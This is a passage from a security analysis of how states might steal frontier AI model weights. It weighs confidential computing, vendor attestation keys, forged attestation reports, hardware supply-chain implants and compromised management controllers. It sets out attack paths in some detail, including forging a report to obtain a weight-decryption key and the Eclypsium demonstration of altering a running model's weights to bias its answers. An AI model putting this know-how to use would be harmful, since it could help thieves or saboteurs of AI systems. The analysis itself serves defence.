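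The gain from confidential computing depends on the cost of the attacks it doesn't stop. A state can take the cheapest route to the weights, so that route sets the cost of the theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking into the host costs $2 million, planting a device in the data centre costs $30 million, and obtaining a vendor's signing key costs $200 million. By blocking the first route, confidential computing would raise the cost of the theft from $2 million to $30 million, which is above the $10 million ceiling of an OC4 operation. Leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so the theft would change from something they can attempt routinely to something they must make a priority. That is a large benefit even if a state willing to spend $30 million always succeeds.

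Suppose that an exploitable flaw in the inference code costs $3 million to find and use. Confidential computing then raises the cost of the theft by only $1 million. A research copy of the weights on a badly protected server would limit the benefit in the same way. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security*, on data centres and model weights, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. If so, many probably still have cheaper routes to close. RAND generally advises organisations to put one level's controls firmly in place before investing in the next, which for most developers would mean working on SL3 before relying on confidential computing.

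RAND's point about costs already paid also limits the argument. A stolen signing key could work against many customers of the same vendor, so a state could spread the cost of obtaining it over many thefts. A device planted on a server gives access only at that site, so the state has to risk planting another at the next one. Confidential computing therefore raises the cost of repeated theft much more if only physical routes remain than if a state can get the vendor's keys. The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that nation states may weigh the economics differently from other attackers. Neither it nor RAND estimates how much confidential computing raises the cost of theft.

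### Whether a state would be easier to catch

Blocking the easier routes can also make a thief easier to detect. Hackers who take over a server from abroad can work from their own offices, and their government can deny responsibility. Recruiting a technician or planting a device puts people where guards and colleagues may notice them and cameras may record them, and the police can arrest an agent inside the country.

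Key release gives defenders another chance to detect an intruder. Every server must request the key to load the model, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of it. An intruder who starts an altered version of the inference code would fail attestation and could leave a record of the attempt. For especially risky models, the white paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights, so that requests at other times fail.

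A TEE also prevents security tools from inspecting a program's memory, which is how many of them look for intruders, as the Confidential Computing Consortium told the US agency. So an attacker who gets inside the TEE is harder to see than one on an ordinary server, unless the developer has built monitoring into the protected software. A forged attestation report may also go unnoticed, because the resulting key request may look legitimate in the log. The detection argument is therefore strongest against a state that has to send people to the site, and weaker against one that can forge a report or exploit the inference code remotely.

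### Where the two sides still disagree

Despite the dispute over the technology, ANSSI and RAND would both add confidential computing to dedicated, guarded servers, and neither would rely on the TEE alone. ANSSI also accepts that the technology can make attacks from the host more complex, which is the main point in the argument that it increases the effort an attacker needs.

Views differ on where a model protected by confidential computing should run. The Confidential Computing Consortium wants owners to assume that the infrastructure is untrusted and rely on the hardware for protection, but ANSSI advises against this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe deploying models on customers' own premises without revealing the weights. According to elsiejang1, American policy since July 2025 has promoted the export of complete AI systems to allied countries, where a local government might put pressure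 on data-centre staff. In such places the trusted execution environment (TEE) would be the main barrier between the weights and the people running the machine. The argument for adding confidential computing to a well-guarded site does not justify moving the weights to a less secure one.

For a guarded site, the remaining disagreements are about how much harder theft becomes once a state can no longer read the weights from the host, and how much a TEE adds for a developer that already limits how much data can leave the building. The first depends on how hard it is to obtain a vendor's keys, alter hardware before delivery, get physical access to a running server or exploit the inference code.

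## Whether a state can obtain or compel the keys behind attestation

A key service checks a signature before it releases the key to the weights, so a thief who can forge that signature can request the key too. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA certify the keys that sign attestation reports, and in some cases they keep copies of those keys. What a state gains by robbing or coercing one of these companies depends on which secret it obtains.

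### Which keys exist and who has copies

Each vendor relies on secrets inside its chips, runs a certificate authority that certifies those chips, and signs the firmware they accept. Intel and AMD also sign microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out each operation.

Intel's protected virtual machines use the attestation system of SGX, an older Intel TEE that shields a single program. Every SGX processor contains a root provisioning key. A small program signed by Intel uses it to calculate a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies the key that signs reports. According to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation of an Estonian data-analysis product, Intel knows every processor's root provisioning key, and users have to trust it to store its copies securely. The copies let Intel certify a new PCK after a security update without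 getting the chip back. In 2016 Intel described generating these keys in HSMs at a guarded, offline facility, but heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that the company no longer provides any documentation on them. Intel does say that it removes all traces of a different key, the root seal key, after burning it into the processor, but that key encrypts stored data and is not used to sign reports.

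Servers with eight GPUs normally have two processors, which need a shared key. Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components* explains that the processors generate a random platform key when the server first starts and send it, encrypted, to Intel's registration service. If the server's owner registers it directly, Intel keeps the encrypted platform key in its database. If the owner registers it indirectly, Intel uses the platform key to derive the public half of the PCK and then discards the platform key. A flag called CachedKeys in the server's certificate records whether Intel kept the key, so a model owner can refuse servers whose keys are in the database.

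Even with indirect registration, Intel's service must calculate the server's public key from its private key, so it briefly has the private key and could sign as the server. The owner must also keep the file containing the encrypted platform key, because Intel will need it again for later certificates. A thief who stole both that file and Intel's decryption key could recover the platform key.

AMD processors can sign attestation reports with either of two keys. The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) comes from a secret unique to the chip. AMD has to certify a new VCEK for each firmware version, so it presumably keeps either the secret or keys calculated from it. A cloud provider loads the other key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), onto its servers. According to enclaive, a confidential-computing company, the VLEK comes from a seed that AMD maintains. AMD's *Versioned Loaded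 Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) shows that one seed covers all of a provider's servers with a given processor generation. The VLEK certificate names the provider but not the chip, so anyone with the seed can sign as any of those servers.

Gu and colleagues found that only one security controller on an NVIDIA GPU can read the chip's burned-in identity key. But much of the design is closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether NVIDIA keeps a copy of the key made during manufacturing.

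| | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret behind the signature | Root key in each processor, or a platform key shared by a server's processors | Secret unique to each chip, or a seed for each cloud provider and processor generation | Identity key in each GPU |
| Vendor's copy | Has the processor root keys; keeps platform keys after direct registration | Has the cloud providers' seeds; probably has chip secrets or keys made from them | Outsiders cannot tell |
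| Certificate authority | One root with separate authorities for single processors and multi-processor servers | Separate root and intermediate keys for each processor generation | One root with model and provisioning authorities below it |
| Code the vendor signs | Microcode and attestation programs | Microcode and security firmware | GPU firmware and reference measurements |

A thief with a code-signing key could sign firmware that leaks secrets, but would still have to load it onto the target machine. Attestation might not reveal the change. AMD's certificates identify firmware by security patch numbers, so a malicious version with the same number would look like the real one. NVIDIA's reports contain hashes of the firmware, which would expose an altered version unless the thief could also sign false reference measurements.

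### How a forged report releases the weights

Suppose a foreign intelligence service has copied a developer's encrypted weights from cloud storage and obtained the VCEK of one of the developer's AMD servers. Its engineers can forge an attestation report on an ordinary computer, without access to the server. They generate a public and private key, then write a report containing the server's chip identifier, the firmware versions the developer requires, the approved measurement of the inference code, and their own public key. Anyone with a copy of the code can calculate its measurement. The engineers then sign the report with the VCEK and attach the chip's genuine certificate.

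The key service checks the signature, follows the certificates to AMD's root and finds the measurement on its approved list. It encrypts the data key with the public key in the report and sends it back. The engineers decrypt the data key with their private key and use it to decrypt the weights, without ever running the approved inference code or using a TEE.

Researchers did much the same in 2025 with an attack called WireTap. They extracted a signing key from an Intel server by tapping its memory and forged reports that passed Intel's own verification library, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. One forged report let them join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and receive the secret seed its machines share. A key stolen from Intel's records would have worked just as well. But an AI developer's key service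 can be much stricter than Secret Network, which was designed to let strangers' machines join.

The thief therefore needs the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service as well as the signing key. The developer can keep the encrypted weights off public networks. If the key service answers only machines inside the data centre, the thief has to take over one of them. A hacked host is enough, because it already carries messages between the TEE and the key service. If the service is online only when a server loads the model, the thief has to act then.

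A forged report must also match the developer's policy. A service can send a random number with each request to stop anyone reusing an old report, but this does not stop a thief who can sign new ones. Requiring a GPU report as well adds little at present, because the TEE.fail researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer. The chip identifier is harder to get around, because a careful service refuses machines that the developer has not approved.

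A thief who controlled the vendor's certificate authority could avoid that obstacle by issuing a second certificate for a server the developer approves. The certificate would contain the chip's real identifier and the thief's own public key.

### Which government can compel which vendor

A state can get a vendor's keys by legal order, by covert theft, or by recruiting someone who works there. Legal orders depend on jurisdiction. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all headquartered in Santa Clara, California, where American courts can enforce orders against them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and it could apply to the vendors' Chinese subsidiaries and staff. But it gives China no practical way to make an American company open a hardware security module in the United States. To steal an American developer's weights, China would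 therefore have to steal the keys or recruit an insider.

A government can also pressure a vendor by threatening its sales. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a blog post a few days later that the company's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and should not have them. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. The dispute still shows that Beijing takes seriously the possibility that the US could compel a chip vendor. It also shows that China can use access to its market to demand technical information, though obtaining information about a design is well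 short of obtaining a signing key.

American law gives the US government more direct powers, though none plainly covers this case. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a secret court can order a company or person to give technical assistance with surveillance. The government must first show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A Chinese laboratory under state control might qualify, but an ordinary commercial developer would not. Section 702 of the same law was written for collecting the communications of foreigners abroad through communications companies, a description that fits a chip maker poorly. Executive Order 12333 governs much American spying overseas, but the government cannot use it to force a private company to help.

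During a criminal investigation in 2013, the FBI obtained orders requiring Lavabit, a small encrypted email provider, to hand over the private keys that protected its customers' traffic. When its founder resisted, a judge fined him $5,000 a day until he complied, and he then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, mainly because he had not raised his legal objections in time, so it never decided whether the government could generally demand such keys.

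In 2016 a magistrate in California ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. A magistrate in New York rejected a similar request that year. Courts have not settled whether they can make a company sign code against its own customers, but there is stronger precedent for demanding an existing key. The federal government has owned about a tenth of Intel since August 2025, although Intel said the stake came with no board seat and no rights to information.

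A court or agency can serve an order directly on an American developer, so a developer that fears its own government has more immediate reason to worry about that than about forged attestation. A secret order to the chip vendor matters more to a foreign developer running its models on American hardware, but it would yield only Intel's or AMD's signing key. American intelligence would still have to copy the encrypted weights and reach the key service.

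### What past thefts and subversions show

States have stolen from security vendors before to reach the vendors' customers. In March 2011 the American security company RSA announced that intruders had taken information about SecurID, its system of small devices that generate login codes. RSA kept copies of the secret seeds that the devices used to calculate those codes. In a letter to customers that June, it confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information in an attempt to break into the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. The director of the National Security Agency later told a Senate committee that China was responsible for the theft.

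Intel's stored provisioning keys closely resemble the secrets stolen from RSA, since both companies kept copies of secrets that were also in customers' devices. But the stolen secrets alone were not enough, because the attackers also needed users' PINs and had to work out who had which device. Lockheed Martin said it had stopped them. RSA's breach does not show how well Intel guards its own records.

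In 2023 a group that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at the US State and Commerce Departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that the intrusion had affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. The theft was discovered only because the State Department kept detailed records of access to its mailboxes. Microsoft could not establish how or when the group had taken the key.

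The Microsoft case is the best evidence that a state can steal a large American vendor's signing key without the vendor noticing. But a login service has to sign tokens all day, while a chip vendor can keep its root key offline and use it rarely. Keys further down the chain are more exposed. AMD generates each VLEK certificate when a provider asks for it, so a working system must be able to use the intermediate key at any time. AMD keeps its keys in HSMs, which are meant to prevent copying.

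A thief who can make an HSM sign for him may not need to copy the key. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, also kept its keys in HSMs, but it had left them ready to sign. In 2011 an intruder broke in and used its signing systems to issue more than 500 false certificates. Someone then used a false certificate for Google to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar was small and its security was poor, so the case is weak evidence about AMD's precautions. But it shows that the computers with permission to use an HSM need as much protection as the HSM.

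In 2022 Lapsus$, a criminal gang with far fewer resources than an intelligence service, broke into NVIDIA and published stolen files that included two code-signing certificates and their private keys. Other criminals used the keys to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, and they were for Windows software, not GPU firmware or attestation.

Intelligence services have secretly owned a security vendor before. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. They rigged the machines it sold so that they could read foreign governments' messages, and the CIA kept control until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. The Swiss NCSC doubts that a chip vendor's collusion could stay secret, but customers kept buying from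 Crypto AG for decades, even after press reports in the 1990s raised suspicions. A public company with tens of thousands of employees and hostile researchers studying its products would be harder to control this way, but an intelligence service could recruit a few of its employees. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had used his access to user accounts to look up information about the Saudi government's critics. A chip vendor can guard against a single recruit by requiring several people to approve any use of a root key.

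An attacker sometimes does not need the vendor's secret key. AMD processors are supposed to accept only microcode that AMD has signed, but Google's researchers found in 2024 that the check relied on an unsuitable hash function, which AMD had built around an example key printed in a public US standard. The researchers could therefore write their own microcode and make processors accept it as AMD's. They demonstrated this by making the random-number instruction always return four. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, let someone with administrator access to the host undermine AMD's protected virtual machines.

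Google reported the flaw in September 2024, AMD gave customers a fix in December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw in February 2025. Nobody had stolen AMD's signing key, and a developer can now require a firmware version with the fix, but processors from several generations had the weakness for years.

In March 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted a root SGX key from Intel's Gemini Lake, a low-power consumer chip, according to Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog. Intel cannot fix this with an update because the key is in the chip's fuses. Nobody has shown that the same method works on Intel's server processors.

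No state is publicly known to have stolen or compelled a chip vendor's attestation keys. Judging by the cases above, covert theft is the most credible of the three routes for a foreign state, especially theft of the device keys that vendors store or theft from the systems that issue certificates. The offline root keys are probably much harder to get.

### How well the replies hold up

Vendors can revoke stolen keys. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* sets out lists of revoked certificates, AMD publishes a similar list, and NVIDIA runs an online service that customers can query. Revocation helps once somebody discovers the theft, but Microsoft's experience suggests that this may take a long time. It may also come too late to protect model weights. Although cancelling a key shuts out a thief who relies on a forged login token, a thief who has once obtained the weights' key can decrypt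 his copy forever.

Vendors may hesitate to revoke keys high in the chain, because doing so would also invalidate every genuine chip that depends on them. AMD limits this problem by giving each processor generation its own root. Unmitigated Risk also notes that, in research published in 2022, SGX machines with known vulnerabilities still passed as trusted months after the vulnerabilities were disclosed.

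An allowlist of known machines helps an AI developer more. WireTap recommends that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines based on attestation alone. A developer that owns its servers can record each chip's identifier on delivery and refuse all others.

An allowlist of identifiers fails against a thief who controls the vendor's certificate authority, because he can issue a certificate that pairs a known identifier with his own key. It also fails against a thief with a stolen VLEK seed, because the VLEK is not tied to any one chip, so he can write any identifier into a forged report. A developer can close both gaps by accepting only keys tied to individual chips and recording each chip's public key along with its identifier. These public keys change with security updates, so the developer has to record new ones over a channel the thief does not control. Intel says these updates generally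 happen no more than twice a year, which makes the work manageable.

Even the strictest allowlist does not help if the thief has the private key of a listed server. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a customer on Intel's forum, Elod, raised the possibility that someone could extract the key before installation and use it months or years later. On multi-processor Intel servers, the owner can reset the machine to generate a new platform key and then remove the old one from the allowlist. That would defeat a thief who had only the old platform key. If the owner then uses indirect registration, Intel does not keep the new key.

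Developers can also hold the decryption keys themselves, so that the cloud provider does not handle them. ANSSI warns that "Bring Your Own Key" services do not achieve this, since the provider still uses the customer's key on the customer's behalf. But even a developer with its own key service relies on the chip vendor to identify genuine TEEs. In October 2025 ANSSI knew of no HSM that could check an attestation report, so ordinary software had to check it and then ask the HSM for the key.

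To depend less on the vendor, the developer could give each server its own credential and require it alongside the attestation report. A forger with Intel's or AMD's keys would then still lack the credential. Storing the credential safely is difficult, however. If the host can read it, a hacker on the host can copy it. If the TEE encrypts it with a key derived from the same secret as the attestation key, a thief with that secret may be able to decrypt it. A separate HSM attached to each server avoids the second problem, but it still needs a way to tell whether a request comes from a genuine TEE or a hacked host.

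Using two vendors in series would add protection if a thief needed the attestation keys of both. Current pairings of an Intel or AMD processor with an NVIDIA GPU don't provide this, because the processor's virtual machine has access to the weights before the GPU does, and a thief can present a report from a real GPU. A developer could split the key that decrypts the weights in two and release one half only to the processor and the other only to the GPU, which would combine them. Current products would need changes to support that.

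The benefit would also depend on how independent the two vendors are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 10 per cent chance of getting a usable key from each. If the chances are independent, it has a 1 per cent chance of getting both. If half of each vendor's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a contractor that works for both, the chance of getting both rises to about 5 per cent. The two vendors are hardly independent against the US government, because the same courts have power over all three companies.

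Public firmware logs address a different danger, the secret signing of a malicious version. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes combining published source code, reproducible builds and signed reviews with a public log that nobody can quietly alter. Apple already does something similar for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests from its devices. It publishes every production build in a log, and the devices won't connect to a server whose measurements are missing from it. If chip vendors did the same, a government that forced one to sign a malicious version would have to publish it in the log, or customers' machines would reject it.

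The chip vendors are some way from this. According to the framework, Intel's TDX module is open source, well documented and reproducible, while AMD's published SEV firmware lacks even basic documentation. Most of NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed. No existing method can confirm at scale that physical chips match their published designs. A firmware log also does not protect against a forged report, because the forger can copy a measurement from the log.

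A public log of chip certificates would help more against forgery. Web browsers already use such logs to catch false website certificates, a practice that spread after the DigiNotar break-in. A developer could watch the log for a second certificate in the name of one of its servers. AMD's current system would need new record-keeping for this, at least for VLEKs, because it gives every VLEK certificate the serial number zero and does not store the certificates it issues. A thief who has copied a chip's existing private key would leave no trace in the log, since he needs no new certificate.

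A developer with its own servers gets the strongest protection by allowlisting individual public keys, using either Intel servers registered indirectly or AMD servers that use only the VCEK, and making the key service hard to reach. A thief would then have few useful targets at the vendor, mainly the secrets of particular allowlisted chips and the ability to sign malicious firmware. These measures would not protect the weights from a state that had Intel's or AMD's cooperation, had copied the encrypted weights, and had reached the key service.

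### What evidence would settle the point

The largest unknown is which device secrets Intel, AMD and NVIDIA retain after manufacture. Each vendor could disclose what it keeps, where, for how long, and how many people must agree before anyone can use it. An outside auditor could check the answers without seeing the keys. If a vendor showed that it kept nothing from which it could calculate a chip's private key, theft from its records would no longer threaten that chip.

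A developer could measure how useful a stolen key would be by testing a real key service. It would give a testing team the private key of one listed server and a copy of some encrypted dummy weights, then see whether the team could obtain the decryption key and whether anyone noticed. A public ruling on whether the US government can make a company sign code against its own customers would clarify that danger, but secret orders might never produce one. Proof that a state had used a forged report would show that the attack is practical. A lack of proof is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because a well-made forgery looks like a normal request in the key service's log.

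## Whether hardware can be altered before it is installed

A state that cannot get a vendor's keys may still be able to tamper with the hardware. An AI server passes through many companies' hands before a developer switches it on, and an agent at any of them could add an implant years before the theft. The threat an implant poses to a TEE depends mainly on its location. An implant inside the processor or GPU is already past the TEE's protections, and the chip will still produce valid attestation reports. An implant elsewhere on the board usually faces the same encryption as a hacker who has taken over the host.

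### From chip design to repair

Chip makers write their designs as code, which software converts into a layout of transistors, and they buy parts of the design from other companies. An engineer secretly working for an intelligence service could add a small circuit that disables memory protection when it receives a particular signal. The vendor would build the backdoor into every chip and certify each one as genuine. Attestation measures firmware and software but not circuits, so the chip's attestation reports would still be accurate and the key service would release the key to the weights.

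The finished layout goes to a foundry, the factory that makes the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain concentrated in a few companies, with TSMC of Taiwan making the chips. Someone at the foundry could change the layout after the designers have finished checking it. One possible target is the random-number generator, which a TEE needs to create the key pair whose public half goes into its attestation report. If a tampered generator could start from only 2³² values (about four billion), a thief who recorded the messages between the key service and the TEE could try every value, recreate the private key and decrypt the key to the weights. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, but the implant would not have to send anything out of the building.

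Next, a packaging plant mounts the GPU beside stacks of memory chips in a single unit. NVIDIA's GPUs hold the weights unencrypted in this memory, and all the data in each stack passes through a control chip at its base. A tampered control chip could therefore read weights, and the GPU's report on its firmware would not reveal the tampering. But the chip could read only the part of the model stored in its own stack, and it would need another component to send many gigabytes out of the server.

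Contract manufacturers solder the chips to boards and assemble the servers. An implant added at this stage to tap the wires between the processor and its memory would read ciphertext, just as an interposer fitted later in the data centre would. An implant on the flash chip that stores the server's firmware could change what the machine runs at start-up and so take over the host.

During shipping, an agent can open a server and reprogram its firmware or swap a part without recruiting anyone at the factory. Swapping the processor is harder because the replacement needs a key that the vendor has certified, but the agent could use a genuine chip whose key a laboratory has already extracted. If the developer first records chip identifiers on delivery, it would approve the substitute, so the vendor should send the identifiers separately before the server leaves the factory.

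Repairs create new opportunities to alter hardware long after delivery. Meta reported in 2024 that, in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faulty GPU memory another 72 times. Spare parts arrive in small boxes, and technicians may install them in a hurry in machines that have already passed inspection. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers keeping the weights hidden from support staff, but only if those staff use the platform's normal controls.

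### What states have done to equipment in transit

The best evidence that states tamper with equipment before delivery concerns the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 internal NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden. It describes how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants and sent the packages on. Photographs show staff opening a Cisco box. In one case, an implant in equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company connected back to the NSA several months later. An NSA catalogue that *Der Spiegel* published in 2013 includes a device that staff fitted to Dell servers during interception. The device worked through the processor's debugging port and cost $500, including installation.

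This is strong evidence that a capable state can intercept servers and that at least one has done so regularly. It is weaker evidence against confidential computing, because the Dell servers had no TEE. The implant helped the NSA control the machine's operating system, but a TEE already treats the operating system as hostile. Modern processors also disable debugging inside a protected virtual machine.

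The evidence of tampering during board assembly is much weaker. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for subcontractors to add tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and added to it in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

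The Bloomberg story is therefore weak evidence that the attack happened, but the method is feasible. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a $2 chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall and used it to gain remote control. His equipment cost about $200.

### Hidden changes inside a chip

In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan manufactured a processor with a hidden backdoor. They added a circuit, which could be as small as a single logic gate, to an open-source design. The circuit stored a little electric charge each time a program performed an unusual operation. If the program repeated the operation often enough, the circuit switched it into the processor's most privileged mode. In a TEE, a hostile host might use a similar trigger to gain access to protected memory.

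Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker might be able to compromise a chip without adding anything to it. In a design modelled on Intel's random-number generator, they changed the impurities that determine how the silicon conducts in a few transistors. The output became predictable to anyone who knew about the change, but the generator still passed its self-test and standard tests of randomness. The wiring looked normal under an optical microscope. A change like this would expose the key exchange described above.

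The two experiments show that someone in a foundry could sabotage a chip in a way routine testing would miss. They do not show that any state has done it, and neither involved an AI accelerator. The best-known public allegation about an accelerator is China's 2025 complaint about backdoors in NVIDIA's H20, which came without technical evidence. But RAND listed a few advanced attacks for which there was no public evidence, because several experts testified that states had used them.

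### Management controllers

Servers normally contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own processor and firmware, which administrators use to run the machine remotely. A single login to the BMC gives control over the keyboard, the power, the start-up disk and firmware updates, as Moore explained in *Lights Out* (2026). Someone who intercepts a server may be able to replace the BMC's firmware without soldering, and the new firmware remains when the owner reinstalls the operating system.

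NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes what an intruder can do through a server's baseboard management controller (BMC). NVIDIA's attack team examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use, and found 18 flaws and wrote working exploits for nine of them. The team then used the BMC's remote keyboard to change the server's start-up settings and took control of the host's operating system without a password. It also wrote directly to the flash chip that holds the host's firmware settings and switched off Secure Boot, which checks the software that a server loads at start-up. NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers also rely on BMCs, although the company says it rigorously evaluates their security.

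Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) are supposed to reject firmware that the manufacturer has not approved. In 2025 the security company Binarly found two ways past this check on Supermicro boards, according to heise's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*. Supermicro has released updates. Binarly's Alex Matrosov told Ars Technica that the affected machines included some in AI data centres (*Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*).

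Attackers already exploit these weaknesses. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* reports attacks using a flaw in AMI's firmware that has the maximum severity score of 10, and warns that an attacker who compromises one BMC can reach all the others on its network. In August 2026 Moore disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in products from Dell, HPE, Supermicro and other manufacturers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that he surveyed over 120,000 BMCs inside corporate networks and found at least one critical flaw in 29 per cent. Open-source firmware has flaws too, and todb's *Lights Out* (2026) discloses ways to bypass the login check in OpenBMC. An AI developer should maintain its BMCs better than the average company does, but a single neglected BMC is enough for a state to exploit.

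There is strong evidence that BMCs can be compromised, but confidential computing should keep most intruders who do so away from the weights. In 2019 a researcher read a server's memory through its BMC, according to the list of earlier work in *DEFCON34 LightsOut*. If that memory had belonged to a TEE, he would have seen ciphertext. An intruder who uses the BMC to switch off the TEE's protections should fail attestation. Eclypsium's *securing supply chains for genai models and hardware* warns that a backdoor in a DGX server's BMC could control all the software on the machine. That warning is fair for an ordinary server but overstates the danger to a working TEE.

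A state can still use a tampered BMC in combination with another attack. Fabricked, a flaw that AMD has since patched, let a hostile host read protected memory, and a tampered BMC is one way to make a host hostile. A tampered BMC can also give a thief with a forged attestation report the connection he needs to the key service.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

In October 2026 the hardware security company Eclypsium published an attack it had carried out, in partnership with NVIDIA, on an NVIDIA computing platform. The attack changed a model's weights while it was running. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the attack as a way to affect a model's reasoning without alerting ordinary security tools. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

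The attacker first needs access to the server's BMC or to its data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. A DPU can read and change the code and data in the server's memory, according to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's report on the research. The attacker can then find the weights and overwrite some of them. Checking the model file beforehand does not detect this, because the change comes after the check. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium calling this an "integrity gap" between the model that was loaded and the one producing answers. The attack takes less than a minute, according to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report.

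Eclypsium sells firmware-checking tools, so it benefits from alarm about firmware. But NVIDIA, which benefits from less alarm, took part in the work, and two independent hardware security experts who reviewed it for CNN found it credible. The demonstration showed sabotage, but a data processing unit (DPU) that can read the weights to change them could also copy them.

Kalaycı reports that the attack works only if the relevant protections are off, and NVIDIA replied that strong controls on memory access block it. A TEE is one such control, since it denies other devices on the board access to its memory. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that confidential computing should be turned on than that it can be bypassed. The attack could also lead to theft indirectly. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that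 a small change could bias a model towards writing insecure code. If a developer used such a model to write its inference code, the model could introduce a flaw that a thief later exploits.

### What the SL5 draft asks for

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls on developers to prevent tampering, starting with their first contract with a chip maker. Developers should negotiate tamper protection and attestation as functional requirements in purchase contracts for accelerators while the chip is still being designed. The draft also calls for chip makers to take anti-tamper measures from the design stage onwards, and for developers to screen outside engineers who work on critical components.

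Developers should keep an inventory of their suppliers, rank them by how much damage each could do, and check them down to the fourth and fifth tiers. They should hold subcontractors to the same security terms and buy only from approved manufacturers. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. Counterfeiters want money rather than weights, but a state could use the same gap in a buyer's checks to supply altered chips. The draft recommends using several suppliers where the market allows it, which is difficult for leading accelerators.

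The draft also mentions the Trusted Foundry programme, through which the US government accredits chip factories for sensitive work. Private companies can use the programme only when working for the government, and the draft says merely that it could be useful for "some components". The programme is unlikely to supply a current AI accelerator. Making the chips in the United States would remove some foreign influence, but only at the stages of production that move there. TSMC produced its first American wafer of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in Arizona in October 2025, but still had to send such wafers to Taiwan for packaging.

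Developers should inspect critical hardware before using it and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. They should also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would catch a protection that has failed or that someone has crudely disabled, but would probably miss one that fails only when it receives a secret signal.

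If an implant gets past these checks, the draft relies on other barriers to keep it from communicating. The most sensitive servers would sit in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding would help against an implant that transmits a stolen key, but not against one that only makes the key guessable while a hacked host records the exchange.

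### How much inspection can find

Inspection works best on boards and firmware. Inspectors can X-ray a board and compare it with a trusted one to look for extra components, though an implant may resemble a legitimate part. They can also read a flash chip directly and compare its contents with the manufacturer's copy. A baseboard management controller's report on its own firmware is not reliable evidence, because tampered firmware can return the expected answer.

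X-ray equipment that can find extra parts on a board does not show whether each of the 208 billion transistors in a Blackwell GPU is correct. Electrical tests can miss a backdoor that opens only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, because trying every possible number at a rate of a billion a second would take almost 600 years.

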